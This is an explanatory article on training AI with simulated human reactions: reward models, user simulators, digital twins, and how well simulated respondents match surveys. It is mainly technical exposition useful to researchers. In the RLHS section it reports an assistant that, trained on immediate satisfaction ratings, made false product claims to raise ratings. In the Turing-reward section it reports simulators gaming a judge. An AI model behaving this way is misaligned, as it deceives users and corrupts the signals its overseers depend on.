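# Using simulated human reactions to train AI: how it works and how far the simulations can be trusted

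## What it means to reward an AI for predicted human reactions

Training on simulated human reactions means adjusting an AI system based on predictions of how people would respond to what it does. A developer has a second model simulate a person's response to the system, converts that response into a number, and adjusts the system so that higher numbers become more common. The second model may simulate one individual, a type of user or a sample from a whole population. Researchers tried early forms of the method on spoken information services in the 2000s, and by 2026 they had applied it to general chat assistants, health coaching and medical interviews.

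*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI health coach in motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the coach draws reasons for change out of the client instead of supplying them. A language model first generates a short persona describing an imaginary client. A client simulator, also a language model, plays that client in conversation with the coach. At a chosen point, the coach generates several replies to the same client message. The simulator answers each reply in several ways, and every branch continues until the conversation ends or reaches a length limit. A separate language model then scores each of the coach's messages from 1 to 5 on empathy, on encouraging talk of change and on handling talk against it.

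Scores are passed back through the branches, so a message's value is its own score plus a discounted average of the values of the messages that followed. An open question with a middling score may still end up with a higher value than the alternatives, because it prompts the simulated client to voice a reason for change, which sets up better coaching later. When one reply does at least as well as another on all three measures and better on at least one, the training algorithm raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The next round uses the updated coach.

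In this design the client's reactions count only indirectly, because the judge, not the client, scores the coach. Long and colleagues also train the client to give replies that bring out poor coaching, so it tests the coach more than it predicts what real clients would say. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) take the idea of rewarding predicted reactions more literally. Before writing the user's next message, their simulator generates the user's private thoughts about the assistant's last answer and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. That rating can serve directly as the training signal.

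The coach is the *policy*, the AI system being trained, viewed as a rule that turns a situation into an output. The *reward* is the number the policy is trained to increase. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target.

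*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns a score for qualities such as helpfulness from people's judgements, because no instrument can measure them directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which they preferred. The researchers used the answers to fit a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour in line with human choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a large language model with a team of 40 contractors. RLHF has since become one of several standard stages in making a chatbot.

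### The notation, and the reward model as a limiting case

Write a for the AI's output, x for the person who receives it, and y for that person's simulated response, which may be a reply, a choice, a rating or a whole chain of later events. The simulator is a probability distribution q(y | a, x): how likely each response is, given this output and this person. A value function u(y) assigns a number to each response. The reward for an output is then

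R(a) = the average of u(y), over people x and over responses y drawn from q(y | a, x).

In practice, a developer samples a few people and a few responses and takes the mean. The conversation so far can count as part of x. If a judge scores both the AI's message and the reaction, as in the health-coaching system, u depends on both a and y.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of a coach's clients feel ambivalent about exercise and 30% resist it, and that u(y) is 1 when a client agrees to a plan and 0 otherwise. If the coach suggests a gym, half of the ambivalent clients and a tenth of the resistant ones agree, so R = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the coach asks what activities they used to enjoy, 40% of both groups agree, so R = 0.40, and training favours the question. If the ambivalent share rises to 90% and each group responds as before, the gym comes out ahead, 0.46 to 0.40. The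 policy's behaviour therefore depends on who is in the population and how u defines success, as well as on the accuracy of the simulator.

An ordinary reward model is what remains when a verdict is the only response left to predict. Let x be a paid evaluator and y that evaluator's judgement of the output. Since the judgements are usually comparisons, Christiano and colleagues assume that each output has a hidden score r, and that the scores fix the chance of a person preferring output a to output b. In its simplest form:

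P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices, then uses r in place of R. Strictly, the reward is the underlying score and not the choice itself, but the score is fitted only to those choices.

In this arrangement, nobody answers the output, acts on it or lives with the result. Lambert points out that in standard RLHF the prompts come from a dataset and the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is a single step. For the same reason, *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a medical agent with simulated consultations of up to 60 messages, treats single-turn RLHF as a degenerate case of sequential decision-making. An evaluator who cares about consequences has to imagine them before judging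 the output. The fuller version has the simulator make that forecast, so developers can read it and compare it with what real people do.

### Why simulate the person at all

The oldest reason to predict human reactions instead of collecting them is cost, which reward models had already reduced. Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience; with a reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions. Training an assistant for conversation is expensive again because each human reply determines what the assistant faces next, so a person must be present to answer as well as to judge. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the user as part of the training environment. Replies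 given to an earlier version of the assistant are of little use once it has learned to ask something else. Liévin and colleagues drew on 57,000 generated cases, and hiring actors to play that many patients, again each time the agent changed, would be a very large undertaking.

Human evaluators also give their ratings long before anyone can tell whether a laptop suits its buyer or a treatment plan works. A simulator can predict the outcome so that the reward can depend on it, provided that the prediction is roughly right.

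Some effects also appear only when many people receive the same output. A side street that saves one driver ten minutes will jam if a navigation app sends ten thousand drivers down it. Simulating each driver alone and averaging the reactions would miss the jam. To capture it, y has to describe what the whole population ends up doing.

Simulation also keeps an AI from harming real people with the mistakes it makes while learning. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained an agent to conduct a psychiatric patient's first interview. On 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the underlying model underestimated the urgency of acute risks 30.5% of the time, and the trained agent did so 12.9% of the time. If the agent had learned on real patients, it would have made such mistakes with some of them. Even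 for the final test, the team asked 32 psychiatrists to play the patients, to avoid exposing real ones to an unvalidated system. Independent psychiatrists scored the trained agent above its untrained counterpart in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs of interviews, but found its recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of cases. Interviewing a psychiatrist who plays a patient is a harder test than interviewing a language model that plays one, but it is still not a test with real patients, and the improvement does not make the agent ready for them.

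### From hand-built users to language models

Designers of spoken dialogue systems faced the shortage of people early. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues explained in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* that training a system required conversations, which could only be collected with a working system. Recorded collections typically held about a thousand dialogues, but training needed roughly ten thousand. Several groups had therefore fitted a statistical model of the user to a small collection and trained the dialogue system on simulated conversations with that model. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) gives the model's usual form as the probability of the user's next turn given all earlier turns on both sides, which resembles q(y | a, x). The turns were mostly dialogue acts, such as a request for a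 phone number, rather than words.

Schatzmann and colleagues built their simulated tourist without any training data. It had a goal, such as getting the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which was a stack of dialogue acts it had yet to perform. If the system offered a wine bar, the simulated tourist added a correction to the top of the stack. The reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue, minus one point per turn. The system trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after roughly 25,000. Forty people then tested the trained system, and 145 of their 160 dialogues (90.6%) ended with a venue that met every requirement.

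The reasoning had barely changed a decade later. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) again notes that learning from scratch takes too many conversations to be practical with real users, and treats the simulator as preparation for further learning with people. *State of the Art of User Simulation approaches for conversational information retrieval* (2022) records that simulators that learned from data with deep networks came into use alongside agenda-based ones. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trace this history to language models and the systematic differences that researchers have since found between simulated and real people.

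A language model can play a user with almost any goal, and it uses ordinary sentences instead of a fixed list of dialogue acts. But the old systems had the advantage that developers could check success against facts, such as whether the bar served beer. A conversation about insomnia or a career has no such check, so the developer has to base the reward on the person's reaction or on a judge's opinion of the exchange.

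### What people do, what they report and what is good for them

A reaction can mean behaviour, a report or an effect on someone's welfare, and these often differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their mathematical model of online media gives each item one value for an impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next item, and another for a reflective self, whose preferences they treat as the person's real ones. The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare but observes only how long they stay. Changes in content that lengthen visits can leave users either happier or worse off, and even a platform with this aim cannot tell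 which has happened by measuring the length of visits more precisely.

Asking people what they think reveals some reactions that their behaviour doesn't show. Naous and colleagues used a language model to label 238,636 user turns from real conversations with ChatGPT. About 14% criticised the assistant and just over 1% praised it. The rest were neutral, such as follow-up questions and changes of topic. Because a user who sees that an answer is incomplete may simply rephrase the request, the researchers wanted a simulator that would also represent the user's unspoken opinion.

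Reports depend on who gives them, though. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a test in which a health-coaching agent's relative advantage was 3.5% according to the people who used it and 10.2% according to coaching experts who read the same conversations. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

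Reported satisfaction can also differ from welfare. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in a simulated shop where customers had to rely on an assistant for product details. Each customer rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Welfare was −1 for a purchase that lacked a required feature, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while welfare fell below zero, and the assistant made false claims, for example that televisions had 8K resolution. The customers were language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people, but the same problem can arise whenever customers rate a claim before they can check it.

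Welfare is the hardest of the possible targets to write into u(y). It was feasible in the shop because the researchers had specified what each customer needed, but such specifications exist for few real users.

Evaluating this kind of training means answering three questions: whether the simulator's predictions, q(y | a, x), resemble how real people react to output a, whether training on those predictions helps real users, and whether the reaction was the right thing to reward. A good answer to one settles little about the others. On the second question, Schatzmann and colleagues set their simulator's parameters by hand and still got a system that worked for most of the people who tried it. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant against a language model playing the user, and although its rewards rose, real people preferred it to the untrained version only about half the time. On the third,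 a more accurate simulator would not have fixed the shopping assistant, because it would have predicted that customers were satisfied.

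## How a simulated person is built

Nearly all current simulators use a large language model to produce q(y | a, x), the distribution of person x's responses to output a. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which developers usually train further to answer as a helpful assistant. To simulate a person, one can describe them to the assistant or *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much human data they use, from least to most.

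### Describing the person in a prompt

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. The developer writes a persona and a situation into the prompt, then treats the model's reply as the person's. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a typical prompt. A small assistant model is told to play a particular survey participant, described by details such as gender, age, politics, religion, education and household income, and to respond from this person's perspective without hedging. The prompt can also include questions the person has answered before, with the answers.

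When a model is given only a description of a person, its reply reflects whatever its training text associates with people of that description. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of 1,052 US adults with the adults themselves. In a check on 200 of them, simulations built from demographic facts gave the same answer as the real person 61% of the time, and the same answer as a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. Participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves. Simulations based on that paragraph still agreed more with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party than with the person who wrote it, by 15.6 percentage points.

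Simulated people built from demographics also differ too little from one another. Their answers had only 70% of the spread of the participants' answers. A developer can generate thousands of personas this way and still get far less variety than they would expect from so many.

### Giving the model a person's own answers

A simulator that imitates one real person using that person's own data is often called a *digital twin*. To build their twins, Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours. The interviewer followed an existing script, from the participant's life story to their views on social issues, and generated follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To query a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt with a new question and an instruction to imitate the speaker. Other versions of the twins used the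 person's survey answers, or both the survey answers and the interview. The paper first appeared in 2024, and its current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

None of this changes the model's parameters. The model finds some answers in the transcript, even when the interviewer asked about something else, and infers others. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions used for scoring and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. On those questions, the combined prompt raised accuracy to 72.8%, from 60.4% with demographics alone. Participants who repeated the survey two weeks later matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered the interview version's accuracy by less than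 a point, which suggests that the facts mattered more than the way people talked.

What people say about themselves predicts their behavior less well than it predicts their survey answers. In five economic games with real money at stake, simulations built from interviews or surveys predicted people's choices no better than those built from demographics. This result matters more than the survey scores for a developer who wants to predict purchases or whether someone will keep to an exercise plan.

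Interviews are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses publicly available interviews instead of recruiting participants, so it is limited to people who have given one. Park and colleagues matched their participants more closely (75.2%) by fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews and their answers to the target questions. This requires real people to have already answered the same question, which nobody has done for an output an AI has just produced.

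### Fine-tuning on behavioural experiments

Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, is an attempt to cover many kinds of behaviour at once. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote every session as plain text, with the instructions first and then a record of what the participant saw, chose and received. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices by minimising

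L = −(1/T) × the sum, over choices t = 1 to T, of log p(yₜ | hₜ).

Here yₜ is the participant's t-th choice, and hₜ is all the text before it. The sum covers only the human responses, so the model is not trained to predict the instructions. L is the *negative log-likelihood*, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people really did.

Centaur's average score on participants kept out of training was 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, while the others assigned 56% and 57%. Centaur still did better when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and when a task offered three options where the closest training examples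 had two. It also beat the original Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

Critics doubt that these scores show that Centaur models people. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur fitted best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose option J, Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still predicted better on two. Centaur did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the context.

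Deleting the instructions is the weakest of these tests, because the remaining text still describes every trial and the points earned, so a reader could work out much of the task. The false instruction is a stronger test, because a person who obeyed it would press J every time. Centaur still predicted the choices of people who had never seen that instruction. Part of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Those patterns are real human behaviour, but a simulator that relies on them and makes little use of the wording is not much help in comparing two messages from an AI.

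*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness: the usual test has the model predict a real participant's next choice from that person's earlier ones, but a simulator in use has only its own earlier choices to build on. Suppose one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. A rule that repeats the previous choice will predict most of a real participant's choices correctly, because people mostly stay with an option that pays. If the same rule makes all the choices itself, it may never switch options, even after the odds swap.

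Centaur showed a milder form of this fault. After the swap, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama switched more convincingly, though it predicted individual choices less well. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. Namazova and colleagues did compare Centaur with people on a card-sorting test with changing rules, a task outside its training set, and found that it made far more errors.

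The two teams reported different results on the *horizon task*, a game about when to explore an unfamiliar option. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone and found that it earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not improve over the course of a game as people's do. Both results can be true because quite different sequences of choices can produce similar totals, but in simulated conversation the sequence matters a great deal.

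Another dispute is whether Centaur thinks as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human behaviour cannot establish that the process is human, because a system with no human-like thought could produce the same outputs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) recommends dropping the claims about cognition and using Centaur to predict behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who needs a reward, because a simulator can be useful without working as a mind does. But critics in Science (2025) also found faults in Centaur's behaviour, pointing out that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A simulated customer with that kind of memory would be a poor judge of whether an explanation is too long.

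*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of volunteers, with 25 synthetic participants per experiment, and found that theories developed from the simulated choices could generalise to experiments with real people. This is some evidence that Centaur is useful for generating hypotheses that will later be tested, a less demanding use than supplying rewards that nobody checks.

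### Learning from the human side of conversations

Most of these experiments offer a few options, whereas chatbot users can write anything. Training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at imitating them, because the training favours replies that are complete, orderly, polite and unambiguous. Real users type as little as they can, leave out details, add requirements later and often stop replying without explanation. Assistant training makes a message such as "no, shorter" unlikely. A prompt can ask the model to play a vague or impatient user, but the model has still been trained to be clear and patient.

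The two roles also call for opposite behaviour, since a user should hold on to a purpose while an assistant should adapt to the other party. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant model plays the user. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other side said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model, dropped its role and tried to answer in about 61% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in about 20%, so a more capable assistant was not a better user. The researchers had told the models to keep messages short, spread information over several turns and make occasional typing errors. Even so, a program for detecting AI-written text gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for messages from real users.

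Their alternative, UserLM, learns from 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. It learns to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far, whereas an ordinary assistant learns to produce the assistant's reply. A special marker at the end of each conversation teaches it when to stop. Training again raises the probability that the model assigns to what people wrote. During training, the model also sees a summary of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o generated from the full conversation. The summary lets developers direct the simulator towards a task. It is deliberately general because the simulator would merely copy out the details of a complete one.

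UserLM stayed in the user's role in 94% of the same tests. Naous and colleagues built it on a base model. Starting from assistant versions instead worsened the fit to real users' messages, and the larger of two assistants was the worse starting point. This supports the explanation that assistants simulate users poorly because of their assistant training, not because they lack ability.

However, UserLM imitates users in general rather than a particular person. In simulated coding and mathematics tasks, it often added demands that were not in its goal, such as a particular name for a function. Real users do this too, but an invented demand can change the task the developer meant to set.

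### Rewarding the simulator for resembling a person

A person could have replied to a message in many ways, but the record holds only one. Training a simulator to imitate more records does not remove this limit. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's responses picked up their tone but frequently expressed the opposite opinion. Several groups have therefore trained the simulator with reinforcement learning, using *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The simulator generates several responses to the same situation, and a language-model judge scores them. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely, so what the simulator learns depends on what the judge scores.

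In an invented example, an assistant sends a traveller a long itinerary, and the real traveller replies "too long, just trains". The simulator produces two candidate replies. Candidate A is "Could you please shorten this to the train connections only?" and candidate B is "whats the cheapest hotel".

A likelihood score depends only on the probabilities that the simulator gives to the tokens of the real reply. Suppose the reply has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The score, which is the average log-probability, is −1.38. If training raises the first probability to 0.2, the score improves to −1.21. The calculation doesn't include either candidate, or other replies the traveller might just as easily have written, such as "way too much, only need the trains".

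To score similarity, the judge picks out the main points of the real reply and rates from 0 to 1 how well a candidate covers them. Candidate A might get 0.9 for asking for the same change, while Candidate B might get 0.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, score indistinguishability instead. Their judge sees the user's earlier messages and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. Its rating s runs from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply does. The reward is

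r(y, y*) = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

where y is the simulated reply and y* the real one. The training objective is to choose the simulator's parameters θ so as to

maximise the average of r(y, y*), with y drawn from q_θ(y | a, x).

Candidate A is too courteous for this traveller, so the judge might rate it 2, which would earn it 0.17. Candidate B has the right manner, and a rating of 4 would earn it 0.5. A rating above 5 earns no more than a 5, because early versions of the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

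Candidate B is the worrying case for anyone training the travel assistant, because it sounds like the traveller but leaves out the complaint. The assistant would get no signal that its itinerary was too long. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest this can happen. When their simulator had only a summary of the user's traits and not their earlier messages, it sounded about as human as before, but its replies matched the content of the real ones less well. When it had both, training for indistinguishability did not reduce similarity.

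Wang and colleagues also asked 360 people to pick out the real reply. In chat conversations, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so even with the cap, people mistook the simulated reply for the real one slightly more often than not. In one of the paper's chat examples, the real user changed the subject while every model stayed with the previous answer, which suggests a reason for the result. On Reddit discussions the figure was 50%, but the task took readers more effort there, and the researchers treat the human results as a check on broad trends.

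Wu and colleagues still aim for similarity but divide it into parts. A comment on a wildfire might combine sympathy for the victims, opposition to a policy and sarcasm. A simulated comment that gets only the sympathy right can earn the same overall score as one that gets only the sarcasm right, so the score gives the model little indication of what to fix. Their system, HumanLM, also generates short descriptions of the user's state, covering belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communication. The judge scores these descriptions against the real response, one dimension at a time, and also scores complete responses. HumanLM later reasons about these states before writing a response.

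In a test, 111 people wrote their own response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was the closest for 41.4% of them, compared with 27.9% for the same base model trained only on overall similarity. But the states are still guesses, because the judge infers them from what the person wrote, and an annoyed person may write a polite reply.

A score also gives little information about what went wrong. Sun and colleagues have the judge write a critique as well, for instance that a simulated user was too polite. Their model, DITTO, produces a draft and then a second version with the critique in the prompt. The judge scores both, and training compares them within the same group. It then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely given the original prompt, without the critique, so the model learns to write the improved version on its first attempt. DITTO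 averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO, though it did slightly worse on two of them.

Some of those tasks measure how capable the model is more than how closely it resembles people. In one, the model earns points for reaching private goals in a social encounter. Others test whether it can keep track of who believes what. People often fail at both, so a simulator that improves on these tasks may behave less like a person even if it understands people better.

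*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods and uses by far the most conversational data. Its simulator first learns to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples. It then trains on 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. From these reports it learns to generate a private thought before each message. HumanLM's training, by contrast, has to infer such states from the response.

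The last stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which trains difficult behaviour directly. Phan and colleagues used a language model to search the same 2,155 conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sort it into 13 types. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never stated. Others include adding requirements once the assistant has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and giving too little information and then blaming the assistant. The simulator has to show an assigned type while talking to a customer-support agent, although a third of the cases assign none. Its reward is

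r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e scores whether the behaviour appears, p its timing, n its naturalness and c its consistency with the facts of the case. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency has only a tenth of the weight. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a convincing performance that contradicts the customer's records can still earn 0.9.

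This stage teaches the simulator how users can be difficult, but not how often they are. Phan and colleagues say that their counts describe only the annotated sample, not users in general. The frequencies matter for training, as in the earlier example of the coach with ambivalent and resistant clients. If too many simulated users refuse to answer questions, the assistant may learn to stop asking.

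## How well simulated respondents match surveys and experiments

To be useful in training, a simulator has to predict which of two outputs people would respond to better. Survey experiments can test something close to this. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group a different message and ask everyone the same questions. The difference between two groups' average answers is the *treatment effect* of one message compared with the other. Researchers can then run the same experiment on simulated people and compare the treatment effects with those from real participants.

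### Predicting which message works better

The strongest evidence for simulated respondents appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not quietly drop disappointing results. The simulator was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received each study's design and answer scales, and profiles of invented participants that listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. It then answered for these people, and Ashokkumar's team compared its answers across conditions to get the predicted effects.

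The predictions followed the real effects closely. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. *Correlation*, written r, measures how consistently two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For predicted effects p and real effects e,

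r = cov(p, e) / (sd(p) × sd(e)).

Here, cov is the covariance, which is positive when p and e tend to be above their averages at the same time, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures spread. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

GPT-4 predicted the results about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. A model could score well by remembering published findings, so the researchers also checked studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high for those studies, and also when open-weight models made the predictions. The economist Bickley, in an account of the study, adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes.

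GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Its predictions were about twice the real size, and taz reports that the human forecasters overestimated too. If GPT-4's predictions were well *calibrated*, the effects it predicted to be four points would average four points, but they were nearer two. This error doesn't affect the correlation, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged.

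The correlation was also lower on a second collection, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though pooled expert forecasts did no better there. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome. Across unrelated experiments, a forecaster can gain some correlation just by knowing which kinds of experiment tend to produce large effects, but this helps little within a megastudy because the interventions all have the same aim. Training usually compares several replies to the same user, so the megastudies are a better guide to how a simulator would perform in training.

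For personalised training, the simulator must also predict who responds to what. *The AI interviewer* summarises an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones. On this evidence, GPT-4 is better suited to choosing one message for everybody than to tailoring messages to each person.

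### Results from newer models

GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and model generations can differ greatly in how well they predict experimental results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

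Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, compared GPT-5.4's choices between life stories with people's choices. They wrote 28 stories, each a few paragraphs long, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. People and the model read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis used 29,748 choices from 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. The human results were unpublished when the model made its choices, so it could not have copied them.

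The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. They also used the choices to calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life or for less hardship at work. The model's values were within 50% of the human ones, and the researchers could not rule out that the two were equal. This is encouraging evidence that the model can predict the size of people's preferences as well as their direction, although an error near 50% would still matter in many decisions.

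Fine-tuning on past experiments also improves predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the models had never seen, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. It had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so a developer could run it during training with little compute.

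### Matching the whole range of answers

Comparing simulations with opinion polls tests whether a simulated population gives each answer as often as the real one does. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared three of its own US surveys, conducted between January and April 2026, with simulated versions that used Claude Opus 4.6. Pew built a digital twin of each respondent included, about 3,400 to 6,700 per survey. Each twin's prompt contained the person's demographic facts, voting history and answers to 71 items from an earlier survey on politics and values. It also included observations about the person, which GPT-5.1 wrote as a social scientist might. The twin answered one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers.

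Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average, and on about 28% of questions the average error exceeded 15 points. Errors were larger within groups, averaging 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, partly because opposite errors cancel when groups are combined. Some errors exaggerated what is typical of a group. For example, in the simulation 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, but the real figure was 43%.

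*How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 47% of questions had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. Researchers call this kind of narrowing *variance compression*, meaning that simulated answers are less spread out than real ones. For example, 20% of adults in the survey had trouble falling asleep every day or most days, but only 1% of the twins did. The training data for an AI health coach built on those twins would include very few of the people who most need help with sleep.

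Simulated people also know too much. Only 52% of adults could identify freedom of the press as a First Amendment right, but 98% of the simulated twins could, even though their instructions said that not knowing things was realistic. An assistant rewarded for satisfying such users would gain little from explaining basic facts.

Simulated survey results depend on which model produces them. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on the same survey and found average errors of 11.4 and 13.3 points respectively. Claude tended to choose middle options such as "somewhat", while GPT tended to choose the ends of the scale. All of GPT's simulated Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% in reality. A developer who changed the simulator halfway through training could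 therefore unintentionally change what the policy learns.

Recent events caused further errors. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' approval was 46% both times. But missing recent news does not explain all the errors, because the average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions Pew had asked in earlier years.

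### Groups that are too different and people who are too alike

When the survey firm Verasight simulated people from their demographic traits, it found that the simulation exaggerated differences between groups and understated variation within them. One question in its paper *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* was how often people had found it easy to get the healthcare they needed. Among real respondents, 73% of those with household incomes below $50,000 answered "always" or "usually", compared with 84% of those above $150,000. Among simulated respondents, the figures were 0% and 96%. The simulation widened the gap from 11 points to 96 and made the answers within each income group almost identical.

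An assistant trained on this population would learn to treat income as a near-perfect predictor of a person's experience. It might offer every poorer user help getting care, though most would not need it, and rarely offer that help to richer users who need it.

One explanation for the compression is that a model tends to give each simulated person the most likely answer instead of sampling from the possible ones. When Verasight asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43% of real respondents chose "somewhat important", the most common answer, while 100% of simulated respondents did. That answer is the best guess for one person about whom nothing else is known, but predicting it for everyone eliminates the variation between people.

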